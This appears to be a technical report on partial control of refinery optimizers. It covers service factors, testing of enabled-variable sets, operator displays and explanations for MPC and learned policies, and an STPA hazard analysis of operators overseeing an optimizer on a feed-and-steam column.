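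A coordinating optimizer can recover some of what is lost by splitting the work among several controllers. Strand describes one on the catalytic cracker at Statoil's Mongstad refinery that exchanged signals with five ordinary MPCs once a minute. It ran in advisory mode from December 2011 until April 2012 and then in closed loop. But the cracker in Boder's account had a similar arrangement and operators still clamped its variables, so splitting the work doesn't by itself prevent clamping.

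### How often optimizers are in service

If free choice keeps optimizers running more of the time, plants that allow it should have higher service factors. The service factor, the usual measure, is the percentage of time that a controller is switched on. An Oil & Gas Journal article cites averages of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon, but it doesn't separate plants that give operators free choice from plants that restrict it. The figures are also old, since the article describes Qin and Badgwell's survey of MPC products as recent.

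The same article gives a much gloomier picture of MPCs over time. It reports that 25% fail within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years. A further 25% keep working with reduced benefits, and only 10% deliver increased benefits. If the failed controllers had stayed off and the surveys had included them, the average service factor could not have been above 35%. The surveys may have left them out, or "fail" may include controllers that were on but did little good. The article doesn't explain where these percentages come from, so they are best treated as a rough warning about poor maintenance.

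An average can also hide large differences between controllers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* describes a monthly report on a controller that was fully in service on only two days. On five other days it ran about a third of the time, probably during the day shift while engineers were present. If it was off for the rest of a 30-day month, its service factor was about 12%. The timing suggests that operators were unwilling to run it without an engineer nearby, although a technical fault could also explain the record.

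Strand gives a higher figure for Statoil, describing normal operation as a service factor of at least 99%. This appears to be a target rather than a measured average. The company had about 90 MPC and optimization applications at the time.

Operators can learn little about partial control from even an accurate service factor. If an operator clamps the feed at its starting value for a month and leaves the steam free, the optimizer has a service factor of 100% but earns only 2 of the possible 12. Allan Kern makes this point in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, and proposes measuring how much each MV moves and counting how often operators change a loop's setpoint, output or mode. Many interventions on one loop may mean that the optimizer controls a variable badly or not at all. *APC Metrics*, a vendor's page, also warns that a controller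 can show 100% service while its individual MVs are in use much less.

Kern sells a competing control method, so he has a reason to criticize conventional MPC, but the distinction is valid. Neither source gives measured figures for individual variables, and there appear to be no published averages. There is even less information on learned optimizers. A later article in PTQ claims higher uptime for one on a catalytic cracker but gives no number. The Yokkaichi policy's record of 35 days without a manual takeover is more useful, but that policy controls only two valves.

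Service records therefore can't show which policy is better. A fair comparison would follow similar units under both policies and record how long each variable was free, clamped or disabled, and how long the whole optimizer was off.

### Can engineers test every set that operators may choose?

The disagreement matters more for a learned optimizer than for MPC, because a trained policy may not respond suitably to a set of variables it wasn't trained on. If operators can choose freely, engineers would ideally test the policy on every set before anyone uses it.

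How much work this takes depends mostly on the number of variables. The figures in the table are for 1,000 simulated runs of each set, with different feeds, disturbances and limits.

| Variables operators can switch | Possible enabled sets | Runs to test them all | Sets with at most one variable missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 3 |
| 8 | 256 | 256,000 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 billion | 21 |

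Testing all the sets for eight variables would take about as many runs as Imubit used to train the Big West optimizer, so it is probably feasible. With 20 variables, engineers could test only some of the sets, and operators with free choice could select one that nobody had tested.

A thousand successful runs also do not rule out occasional failures. If a policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, if the simulated conditions resemble the real ones.

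Engineers could save time by choosing a set at random for each run, but they might miss a bad one. Suppose a policy with eight variables works perfectly in 255 of the 256 sets and fails 10% of the time in the other. A random run has only about a 0.04% chance of revealing the problem, so 1,000 runs would miss it about two times in three. An operator who selected that set because of a broken valve might use it for a week at a 10% failure rate, despite the good average across all the sets.

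The simulator can also be wrong about the sets that engineers most need to test. Suppose that in the plant's history, operators always added 3 units of steam for every 5 units of feed. If F and S are the changes in feed and steam, the true change in impurity is F − S, which in those records always equals 0.4F. A model that gives feed an effect of 0.4 and steam no effect would fit the history perfectly. With the feed disabled, an optimizer trained on that model would cut the steam by 5 to save money, expecting no change in impurity. In the real column, the impurity would rise by 5 and exceed its limit by 3. More simulated tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the simulator would contain it too.

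Real plant histories are rarely so uniform, but two variables that usually move together cause a milder version of this problem. Engineers can correct it with step tests, in which they move one variable at a time and measure the plant's response. MPC projects routinely include these tests. A learned optimizer that must work with missing variables needs them just as much, even with years of historical data.

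Engineers can test only a few sets of variables on the plant itself. Darby and colleagues estimate that commissioning takes two to three weeks, which would be enough for 14 to 21 sets if each took a day. An eight-variable optimizer needs nine tests to cover the full set and each set with one variable missing. It would be sensible to include all nine sets on any short list, because a faulty meter can remove a variable whether or not operators are allowed to. If the list contained only the full set, every such fault would switch the optimizer off.

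Supporters of free choice could object that nobody tests large MPCs on every combination of variables either. Plants accept this because operators are watching and the ordinary limits, alarms and interlocks remain active. The same protections apply to a learned optimizer, but they wouldn't stop it from wasting steam while every reading stayed within limits.

For a small optimizer like Big West's, engineers can test every set of variables and then let operators choose freely. For a larger one, they could let operators choose freely among the tested sets and have the optimizer only give advice when any other set is selected. They could also use an offline copy to simulate a new set from the plant's present state before an operator selects it. Big West's engineers already run what-if cases on the simulator before making recommendations to operators. One such run takes much less work than testing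 every set in advance, but it covers only the conditions at that moment, which may change before the operator restores the missing variable.

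## Displays that show what the optimizer is doing and why

Training helps operators predict what an optimizer will do, and locked limits leave them with fewer cases to predict. A better display could further reduce how much they have to predict, because the control computers already hold most of what they need to know: which variables the optimizer can move, which limits it has reached and what it plans to do next. Forbes and colleagues argued in 2015 that many industries need easier-to-use versions of existing control algorithms, not necessarily better algorithms.

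### Pages of numbers

Early MPC screens displayed much of this information as tables of numbers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a page from a controller for a cracker's reactor and regenerator. The page has about 30 fields, all for one CV, the temperature of the regenerator bed. The temperature is 579.3, the controller predicts that it will settle at 581.36, and the limits are 400 and 600. Tuning settings, such as two error weights and the number of bad readings allowed, are mixed in with these numbers.

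To see whether the temperature is near a limit, the operator has to find and compare the right numbers. The slides give 20 to 30 CVs and six to eight MVs as typical for such a controller, so a full check could mean reading about 30 pages like this one.

The effects of the MVs on the CVs were on a separate page, in a matrix of gains and delays. *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent document describing a replacement for these screens, notes that process engineers often used the matrix but operators generally did not. Trend plots were so large that users had to view them one at a time, and changing a limit often meant going to another screen. An operator who wanted to know why the optimizer had cut the feed had to remember numbers from one page to the next. According to *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*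 (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023), newer packages have not solved the problem, and the industry's existing tools are awkward, static tables.

### The MPC Elucidator

Guerlain and colleagues found in their task analysis that these pages did not effectively help operators monitor a controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it. They designed the MPC Elucidator as an alternative. Its main principle, which they call representation aiding, is to show important relationships graphically, so an operator can see that a temperature is near its limit without comparing two numbers.

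Each variable has a small symbol that changes with its state. MIT OpenCourseWare lists ten versions of this symbol, and the table shows what seven of them would mean on the feed-and-steam column.

| What the symbol shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator's limits inside the engineers' hard limits | Feed limited to +1, with a hard limit of +5 |
| The operator's limits equal to the hard limits | Feed limited to +5 |
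| A value very close to an operator's limit | Impurity just below +2 |
| A value beyond an operator's limit | Impurity clearly above +2 |
| A valve fully open or closed | Steam valve fully open |
| A variable the optimizer tries to maximize | Feed |
| A variable the optimizer tries to minimize | Steam |

The first symbol is the most useful for partial control because it makes a clamp visible. An operator who sees the feed's upper limit far inside its hard limit can tell that someone has tightened it, even though the feed still shows as enabled. This only works if engineers have defined hard limits, and another of the ten symbols marks variables that have none.

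The maximize and minimize symbols come from the optimizer's cost coefficients and don't predict its next move. For example, with both variables enabled, the optimizer raises the steam even though steam is marked "minimize".

The slides are also inconsistent about when a value counts as close to its limit. One list gives 0.1% and another gives 1%. If the percentage refers to the limit itself, the warning symbol for the regenerator temperature would appear at 599.4 with the 0.1% threshold and at 594 with the 1% one. With an optimizer that normally runs at its limits, the symbol would appear much more often at the 1% threshold.

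*Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* describes a display so similar to the Elucidator that it is probably the same design or an early version of it. The display divides one screen into three regions. The first is an overview for shift changes and routine checks. It shows the controller's mode, whether it is optimizing or handling constraints, the number of seconds since it last ran, and a short list of critical variables. Small icons show the shape of each variable's recent trend, and a larger plot shows how well the controller is meeting its economic objective.

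The second region contains the gain matrix, with a small gauge beside each variable, so the operator can see an MV's effects alongside its remaining range. The third region shows details of the variable the operator selects. The operator can change a limit there by dragging a marker along a gauge, and a log lists the changes.

The patent also describes an indicator that compares the number of available MVs with the number of CVs that are at or beyond a limit or tied to a setpoint. On the column, it would normally show two MVs and one CV. If the operator disabled the steam, it would show one of each, a warning that the optimizer has no MV to spare. However, the indicator could mislead operators if the software counts a clamped variable as available.

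The lecture slides list logging and what-if trials among the ways to support operators. A what-if trial shows the result of a change before it is applied to the plant. An operator who tried lowering the feed limit from +3 to +1 would see the steam target fall from +1 to −1, and could decide whether that was acceptable. Without a log of the change, the next shift might think the drop in steam was a fault.

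There is little evidence about how well the Elucidator worked. Guerlain and colleagues claim in their abstract that effective interface design can make advanced automation simpler to operate and easier to understand, but they mention no test of the display with operators. Elnawawi reports that they consulted users extensively during the design, but also that industry partners said plants had not adopted the product as widely as expected. Its price or the effort of installing it could explain this as easily as its design could.

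### Tracing a feed cut through the gain matrix

Elnawawi's own tool, built in 2020 for the cracker controller at Burnaby, shows the gain matrix as a heat map. A cell is green if raising the MV raises the CV, red if it lowers the CV, and white if it has no effect. Elnawawi first tried shading the cells by the size of each gain. But only about 13% of the gains were nonzero, and they ranged from about −1,000 to +2,500, so a few huge values stretched the colour scale and almost everything else looked white. The industry partners said that users often care more about the direction of an effect than its size, so Elnawawi chose the three colours instead.

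The result is readable, but strong and weak variables look the same, so an operator could not tell from the colours that the optimizer might need to move a weak MV very far. People with the most common form of colour blindness would also find it hard to tell red from green.

When a user selects a variable, the tool sorts the matrix to bring the related variables together. Clicking on a cell plots the history of its MV and CV. Elnawawi used these functions to investigate a drop in the feed rate at about 3 a.m. on 30 January 2020, apparently the feed cut at Burnaby described earlier. The search worked backwards from the symptom:

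1. Sorting by feed rate left 36 directly related variables. Elnawawi plotted their behaviour around 3 a.m. and found three likely suspects. After discussion with the industry partners, one remained: the pressure difference across the de-ethanizer, a column that separates ethane from heavier hydrocarbons.
2. Sorting by this pressure difference led to the steam supply to the column's reboiler, which had started rising well before the feed fell.
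3. Sorting again led to the ethane content of the liquid leaving the bottom of the column, which had reached its upper limit.

The controller had added steam to boil off the ethane. The extra vapour raised the pressure difference until it also reached its limit, so the controller cut the feed to relieve the column. The feed-and-steam optimizer behaves in much the same way, adding all the steam it can before it cuts the feed.

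An operator can correctly trace the optimizer's action to a reading that is itself wrong. The Burnaby controller estimates ethane content from temperature and pressure, and a gas chromatograph corrects the estimate. If the chromatograph goes offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. If nobody does, the estimate can reach a limit when the real ethane content has not, and the controller will act on the estimate. Elnawawi doesn't suggest that this happened in January 2020, but an operator who traces a feed cut to high ethane should check the chromatograph before looking for excess ethane.

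A second tab shows the state of every variable over time, with red for the upper limit, blue for the lower limit, black for out of service and white for none of these. Elnawawi explains that when a CV leaves its limit, an MV has reached one. An operator could therefore look at 3 a.m. for cells that turn from white to red or blue, instead of reading 36 plots. But the tab doesn't show which of these changes are connected.

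The tool used stored data rather than a live connection. Steady-state gains don't show how quickly a variable responds. Elnawawi left more extensive testing for later. The January diagnosis needed much process knowledge from the industry partners, so it is weak evidence that an operator could find the same cause during a shift.

### Which variable is holding which limit

*Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) automates part of this search by identifying which manipulated variable is mainly responsible for holding each controlled variable at its limit. The method analyses the linear program inside a model predictive controller, so it can't explain a trained policy.

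The method uses the fact that every CV at a limit takes up one MV. The number of CVs at limits therefore equals the number of MVs that are not at their own limits. In one of Siang and O'Connor's examples, there are two of each, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Invert the matrix of gains between the two MVs and the two CVs. This shows how far each MV would have to move if one CV changed by one unit and the other stayed where it was.
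2. Multiply each of these moves by the cost of the MV. In symbols, MV i contributes wᵢⱼ = cᵢ(G⁻¹)ᵢⱼ to the shadow price of CV j, where cᵢ is the cost and G is the matrix of gains. For CV1, the contributions are −81.37 from MV1 and 25.14 from MV2, which add up to a shadow price of about −56.2.
3. Adjust the signs so that a negative number always means the MV is helping to reduce costs. Then scale each column so that its most negative number is −1.
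4. Match each CV with a different MV so that the total is as low as possible.

After the third step, the numbers are:

| | CV1 | CV2 |
|---|---|---|
| MV1 | −1 | −1 |
| MV2 | 0.31 | −0.92 |

MV1 is the best match for both CVs, but it can be paired with only one. Matching MV1 with CV1 and MV2 with CV2 gives a total of −1.92, while the opposite arrangement gives −0.69, so the method selects the first arrangement.

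Siang and O'Connor applied this to every minute of a 200-day period on a controller with 30 MVs and 63 CVs. Their display lists the three most common states of each MV, which together covered over 99% of the observations for that MV. One MV held the same CV at its upper limit 99.4% of the time, and another spent 96.5% of the time at its own lower limit. A final column shows any rarer states, such as one MV's pairing with a CV that it held for only 0.001% of the period, or about three minutes.

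On a live screen, coloured dots mark the current pairings between manipulated variables (MVs) and controlled variables (CVs). Green means a pairing matches the controller's design. Yellow means someone has wrongly clamped the MV, or the MV is holding a CV it wasn't meant to hold. Red marks a CV whose limit the controller has stopped enforcing because it can't satisfy all the limits at once.

With both variables enabled on the feed-and-steam column, this display would show the feed at its upper limit and the steam holding the impurity. If the operator disabled the feed, the steam would still hold the impurity but would move down instead of up. The pairing therefore shows the steam's purpose but not which way it will move. If the operator disabled the steam instead, the display would show the feed holding the impurity.

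### Explaining a learned optimizer

Showing one gain for each pair of variables is of little use if the gains keep changing. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner (2025) describe a simulated reactor in which the effect of feed on a by-product varies more than tenfold. They work for oPRO.ai, which sells an optimizer that uses a neural network as its process model.

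A set of response curves takes the place of a gain. The software picks a range of operating conditions from the plant's history. For each condition, it holds the manipulated variables constant until the network's prediction settles, so that the effects of earlier moves don't distort the result. It then changes one variable by one unit and plots the predicted response. One example plot has three curves, labelled low, medium and high, for the effect of cooling water on the reactor's temperature. Engineers check the direction and size of each response and how long it takes. If the direction changes between conditions, there should be a physical reason.

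These sensitivity plots can also expose a bad model. In the earlier example of a misleading plant history, the trained model predicted that steam had no effect on impurity. Its curve of impurity against steam would be flat, which anyone who had run the column would recognize as wrong.

But the curves describe only the process model, not the moves the optimizer will choose. In oPRO.ai's system, a genetic algorithm chooses moves by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the best. The curves might correctly show that more steam lowers the impurity while the algorithm cuts steam because the product is purer than necessary. To anticipate such moves, operators need predicted trajectories, which show the planned moves and how the process is expected to respond.

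Some vendors already offer displays that show what the optimizer is doing. Imubit's marketing page *Operations Center* describes charts and matrices that show the controller's status, projected moves and predictions. Operators can change constraints and move limits in the same application, and engineers decide how far operators may change the constraints. The page gives no evidence of how well operators understand these screens, but the choice of information is sensible.

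A policy that outputs only its next move needs a simulator to produce a trajectory. The simulator predicts the plant's response to the first move, the policy chooses a second move from that prediction, and so on. Errors build up with each step, so the first few moves are the most reliable. The simulation also has to account for disabled and clamped variables, or it will predict moves that the DCS won't carry out.

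Linares and Spinner also describe an "Economics" tab for an optimizer that distributes naphtha, a gasoline component, among three treatment units. The tab breaks down the economics by stream and by product quality, and compares current operation with both the optimum and the point where the plant would settle without further moves. Users with permission can change prices or turn off parts of the objective. This is useful, but it gives operators more modes to track. In the column example, turning off the cost of steam would remove the optimizer's reason to cut the steam when the feed was disabled, but the list of enabled variables would look the same.

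Another method is attribution, which divides a move among the inputs that caused it. Suppose the feed becomes dirtier, which adds 1 to the impurity, and at the same time someone lowers the feed's upper limit from +5 to +4. The dirtier feed requires 1 more unit of steam and the lower limit requires 1 less, so the steam stays at +3. An operator watching the steam would see no change, but an attribution would list both causes.

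Attributions are less clear when a variable reaches a limit. Suppose someone raises the feed limit from +3 to +5, the dirtier feed adds 4 to the impurity, and the steam rises from +1 to its maximum of +5. If the feed limit changed first, each change would account for 2 units of the steam increase. If the feed became dirtier first, it would take the steam to its maximum and the new feed limit would add nothing. The Shapley value, a common solution, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders, which assigns 3 units to the dirtier feed and 1 to the feed limit. Returning the feed limit to +3 would still leave the steam at +5, although an operator who saw this attribution might expect it to fall by 1.

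A counterfactual answers that kind of question directly by showing what the optimizer would do in different circumstances. With the feed disabled, the display could read, "If feed were enabled, steam would rise by 3 instead of falling by 2." An MPC can calculate this by solving its problem again with the feed available. With a learned policy, the software would change the feed-status input and run the policy again. A policy without that input would give the same output both times, making the comparison worthless. The display should also make clear whether the comparison assumes the feed is enabled now or has been enabled all morning, because the second would require simulating the whole morning.

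Large language models could let operators ask for any of this in ordinary words. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses them to explain reinforcement learning agents, and draws on earlier work on counterfactuals and on benchmark problems in process control. In a control room, the safest approach would be for the language model to turn a question such as "Why is the steam falling?" into a request for a calculation, and then report the result. If it generated the reasons itself, it could give a convincing account of how distillation columns usually behave that had nothing to do with the optimizer's decision. Each answer should also show the timestamp of its data, since changing a limit could make the answer wrong within minutes.

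### An example display for feed and steam

Suppose the feed pump begins to vibrate, and at 11:30 an operator lowers the upper limit on the feed from +5 to +1. By 11:32 the optimizer has reduced the feed to +3 and the steam to +1. A display for partial control could show the following.

| Part of the display | Content at 11:32 |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Writing setpoints; next calculation at 11:33 |
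| Enabled variables | Feed, steam |
| Feed | Now +3, going to +1. **Clamped:** upper limit +1, normally +5 |
| Steam | Now +1, going to −1. Normal limits |
| Active constraints | Feed at most +1; impurity at most +2 |
| Next moves | Feed −1, steam −1 |
| Reason for steam move | Less feed brings in less impurity, so the column needs less steam |
| Without the clamp | Feed would go to +5 and steam to +3 |
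| Last mode change | 11:30: operator lowered feed limit because of pump vibration |

The display shows where the steam goes because an operator can't predict this from the word "clamped" alone. It also shows the normal limit beside the current one so that an operator on the next shift doesn't have to remember it.

The software could take the normal limits from the controller's documentation. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025), a poster about a 47-variable controller at the Slovnaft refinery, similarly compares the ideal limits with those that operators use. The operator would have to enter the reason for the change, perhaps by choosing from a short list.

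Now suppose that at 14:05 the steam loop stops receiving valid setpoints and drops to automatic. The feed stays at +1 and the steam at −1, but the display should change at once to show that only the feed is under the optimizer's control and that the steam will stay at −1 until the operator adjusts it. It should also warn that the optimizer will cut the feed if it gets dirtier. The new entry, "14:05: steam loop dropped to automatic, no valid setpoint received", should stay on the screen until the operator acknowledges it. The entry from 11:30 should stay too, because the feed is still clamped.

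The display should read each loop's actual mode from the DCS, because the optimizer's own status may still show it controlling the steam when it isn't, especially if the fault is in its connection to the DCS. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (2005) uses control theory to set out distinctions that automation displays should respect, including in how they treat modes, and argues that designs in some nuclear plants ignored them. On the column, the display should show separately what the optimizer requested, what the loop accepted and what the process did, rather than merging them into one status light.

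This is only a sketch, and it would take experiments with operators to find out whether it helped them.

### Can operators rely on the explanations?

Even with linear MPC, an explanation can be convincing without matching the calculation behind the move. Siang and O'Connor say there is no accepted way to tell which pairing of MVs and CVs is correct, although the pairings their method produced on large real controllers made engineering sense. A change in costs can also alter the pairings without changing the optimizer's solution. The risk of a mismatch is greater with a learned policy if the explanation comes from a simpler model that imitates the policy.

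Engineers can test a display's explanations in simulation. If the display attributes 1 unit of steam to dirtier feed, steam should fall by 1 unit when they run the optimizer with clean feed. If a type of explanation often fails this test, it would be better to leave it out and show only the limits and planned moves, because these come directly from the optimizer and the DCS, while the reasons are partly an interpretation.

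An explanation may also describe full control when the optimizer controls only some of the variables. The policy described earlier has no input for the enabled set, so with the feed disabled, software that explained its output would report that the steam was rising to clean up extra feed, although there would be no extra feed. The display should instead compare the requested moves with those the DCS accepted, and show "Feed move of +5 blocked. Steam is still rising by 3." The operator would then know that the optimizer was wasting steam.

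Historical displays have a similar weakness, because most of their data may come from normal operation. A yellow dot beside an unusual pairing might only mean that a technician was repairing the feed meter. Engineers could keep separate records for each enabled set, but the rarest sets would have little history.

A screen can show operators more information than they can use. The example display needs nine rows for only two MVs, and the controller on the Burnaby cracker is far larger. Elnawawi says Guerlain and colleagues were aware of this problem, and notes that a single picture may be impractical for so many relationships. A summary could leave out every variable that is in its normal state and not about to move far, and the operator could open the details when needed. The 200 days of data from Siang and O'Connor's controller suggest this would shorten the list considerably on an ordinary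 day.

The list would be longest during an upset, when several variables may reach limits or drop out at once and the operator has little time to read. The most urgent items, such as a steam loop that now needs manual adjustment, should therefore come first. Planned moves could come next, and explanations could appear only when the operator asks for them. The designer also has to be careful with warnings, because operators can stop paying attention to alarms that cycle around a limit, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out. An optimizer keeps the impurity at its limit on purpose, so a light that flashed whenever the impurity reached +2 would flash for most of the shift.

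## Modelling the operator as a controller of the optimizer in STPA

Some safety engineers would use a hazard analysis to decide what a display's operators need to know about the optimizer. They start with unacceptable outcomes and work back to the operator actions that could cause them and the mistaken beliefs behind those actions. Then they write design requirements to correct those beliefs or make them harmless. Engineers can test a design against these requirements before anyone uses it on shift, so the plant relies less on training.

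System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, suits this purpose because it looks for accidents in which nothing breaks as well as those caused by failures. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software followed a rule for replacing a badly placed missile with another and fired a live one. Apparently nobody knew about the rule. An optimizer that loses control of a variable also looks for another way to reach its goal, and it can surprise an operator in the same way.

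### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. The analysts agree on the losses to prevent and on the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
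4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect.

A loss can be anything the people concerned refuse to accept, including lost money. For the feed-and-steam column, a real analysis would begin with injuries, fires and damaged equipment, and with hazards such as excess pressure. Two milder hazards are enough to show the method: the product contains too much impurity, or the column wastes steam.

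"The analyser fails" is one possible cause of a bad state, so it would not count as a hazard. The handbook leaves causes until the last step so that analysts don't settle on the familiar ones too early.

### Two paths to the same valve

In the control structure, each controller is above whatever it controls, sends commands down to it and receives feedback from it. The column's operator is above the optimizer, the optimizer is above the feed and steam loops, and the loops are above the valves.

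The operator can control the steam valve through two paths. In the first, the operator enables or disables steam or changes its limits, the optimizer calculates a setpoint, and the steam loop moves the valve. In the second, the operator bypasses the optimizer by switching the steam loop to automatic and entering a setpoint, or to manual and entering a valve opening. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aircraft, where pilots normally let the automation control the wheel brakes but can bypass it in an emergency.

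Analysts work out what feedback each path needs by listing the operator's responsibilities and asking what the operator has to know to carry them out.

| Path | Responsibility | What the operator has to know | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the optimizer | Choose the enabled set | What the optimizer will do with the variables it keeps | Planned moves for the proposed set |
| Through the optimizer | Set limits | Whether a new limit changes the plan | Current limits, normal limits and resulting targets |
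| Through the optimizer | Step in when it goes wrong | Whether its moves reach the valves | Setpoints requested and setpoints accepted |
| Straight to the loop | Adjust steam by hand | Where the impurity is heading | Impurity, feed quality and recent moves still taking effect |
| Straight to the loop | Take steam over and hand it back | Who or what is writing the setpoint | The loop's actual mode and the source of its setpoint |

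Most of these items also appeared in the example display, but the table gives a reason for each one that a reviewer can check. If someone proposes dropping the source of the setpoint to save space, the table shows which responsibility depends on it.

A command on one path can also affect the other. When the operator switches the steam loop to automatic, the optimizer can no longer adjust the steam, even though nobody has touched the optimizer's screen. The loop's mode therefore has to reach the optimizer as well as the operator. Thomas (2018) uses the same diagram for human and computer controllers. Each has a model of the process, a way of choosing actions, and feedback that should keep the model correct. An optimizer that doesn't receive the loop's mode will calculate with the wrong information, just as an operator who doesn't know the mode may act on the wrong information.

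### Unsafe actions by the operator

A control action can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types are provably complete. Completeness means that every unsafe control action fits one of the types, but analysts can still miss some of those actions.

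The table covers only the operator, since the optimizer and the loops would have their own lists. It assumes the learned policy described earlier, which has no input for the enabled set.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The operator disables steam while the policy keeps raising feed | Too much impurity |
| Given | The operator lowers the feed's upper limit while the policy keeps steam high | Wasted steam |
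| Not given | The operator does not add steam by hand when the steam loop has dropped to automatic and the feed is getting dirtier | Too much impurity |
| Wrong order | When taking over both variables, the operator disables steam well before feed | Too much impurity |
| Too early | The operator re-enables feed before the steam loop is accepting setpoints again | Too much impurity |
| Stopped too soon | The operator is raising steam by hand and stops while the impurity is still heading above its limit | Too much impurity |
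| Continued too long | The operator goes on adding steam by hand after the feed has become cleaner | Wasted steam |

Disabling steam is unsafe here because the policy still raises the feed as if steam were available to purify it. The same action would be harmless with MPC, which would recalculate without steam. The description of an unsafe control action therefore has to include its context. Listing only "operator disables steam" would seem to forbid something operators have to do whenever the steam valve sticks.

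The context has to be the true state of the plant, not what the operator believes. "The operator disables steam, thinking the optimizer will hold back the feed" mixes an action with one of its possible causes. Only an action that goes on for some time, such as adding steam by hand, can stop too soon or continue too long. Disabling steam is a single command, so analysts would record a forgotten switch as re-enabling steam too late, or not at all.

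The action counts as unsafe in STPA even if an alarm or a laboratory test could catch the impurity in time, because STPA is a worst-case method and those safeguards may fail.

### From two loss scenarios to requirements

Suppose the steam valve begins to stick at 10:00, when feed and steam are both at their starting values. The operator disables steam so that a technician can work on the valve. Last month this operator worked on a unit with MPC, which holds back feed when it loses steam, so the operator expects the same here. The screen correctly shows feed enabled and steam disabled, but the policy raises the feed by 5. The analyser takes 20 minutes to report the impurity, so by the time the operator sees a problem, a lot of extra impurity is already on its way.

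All the feedback in this scenario was correct. The operator knew the mode but was wrong about how the optimizer behaves in it, so a clearer "disabled" label would not have helped. The analysts could write three requirements:

- With steam disabled, the optimizer must not raise feed so far that the predicted impurity exceeds its limit. Engineers can test this in simulation by disabling steam at its starting value. The feed must stop at +2 or below, and at +1 or below if the feed has also become dirtier by 1.
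- If nobody has tested the optimizer with the selected enabled set, it must stop writing setpoints and only give advice. The test is to select an untested set and check that no setpoint reaches the loops at the next cycle.
- Before the operator confirms the command, the screen must show where the feed will go. Engineers compare that figure with the simulated result for every set they have tested.

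The first of these protects the product even if the operator never learns how the policy works. Thomas gives a similar example from cars. The US road safety agency criticized one type of gear shifter because its poor feedback made drivers more likely to select the wrong gear. The Audi A8 has a similar shifter, but its software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out.

The other scenario begins at night with both variables enabled, feed at +5 and steam at +3. At 02:10 the steam loop stops receiving valid setpoints, drops to automatic and holds steam at +3. The optimizer's page still shows "automatic", so the operator believes the optimizer is adjusting the steam. At 03:00 the feed becomes dirtier by 2. The policy leaves the feed at +5 and requests 2 more units of steam, but the request never reaches the loop. The impurity rises to +4, 2 over its limit, while the operator waits for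 the optimizer to correct it.

The optimizer's calculation contains the same mistake as the operator's mental model, because it assumes that the last steam move took effect. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, especially where no feedback shows whether a command worked. Again there are three requirements:

- Within 10 seconds of the steam loop leaving remote cascade, the optimizer's page must show that the operator is now responsible for steam, and the message must stay until the operator acknowledges it. Engineers can interrupt the setpoints during commissioning and time the message.
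- If the loop has not accepted a steam move by the next cycle, the optimizer must treat steam as unavailable. In the test, with steam held at +3 and the feed dirtier by 2, the optimizer must cut the feed from +5 to +3.
- In an unannounced simulator exercise, operators must recognize within 5 minutes that they have to adjust the steam. If several of them don't, the engineers have to change the design.

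The times are illustrative. The handbook's constraints use "TBD" until engineers can work out the values. Here, the values would depend on how quickly the impurity can reach its limit.

Some scenarios start with a correct command that has no lasting effect. An operator might enter a steam setpoint while the loop is still in remote cascade. Depending on the DCS, the loop may refuse the entry, or the optimizer may overwrite it a minute later. A suitable requirement is that a loop accept setpoints from only one source at a time and visibly reject any others.

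European law requires similar results in more general terms. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, noticing unexpected behaviour, overriding them and stopping them safely. It would probably not cover an optimizer that only improves profit, but it would cover one that acts as a safety component in supplying gas, heating, water or electricity, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as utilities and 2 August 2028 for products. Official guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025),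 published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies, advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep people involved in decisions and to make sure that AI can fail safely. A stop button would help satisfy both the law and the guidance, but it would not have prevented either loss scenario, because neither operator knew there was a reason to press it.

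### Explaining why the operator would act that way

Basic STPA gives only general reasons for a controller's mistaken beliefs, such as missing or misinterpreted feedback. Researchers, mostly at MIT, have since added more detail about human controllers.

*Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thornberry, 2014) added two categories of cause, for a total of five. The new categories are flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and inappropriate affordance of action, where an affordance is what an object or situation invites someone to do. Thornberry used them to rework an earlier analysis of a proposed air traffic manoeuvre, and found additional causes and more specific unsafe actions. On the column, an analyst could use the detection category to flag a small grey label that operators miss at night. The affordance category would lead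 the analyst to question a screen on which disabling steam takes one click but restoring it takes five clicks and a password.

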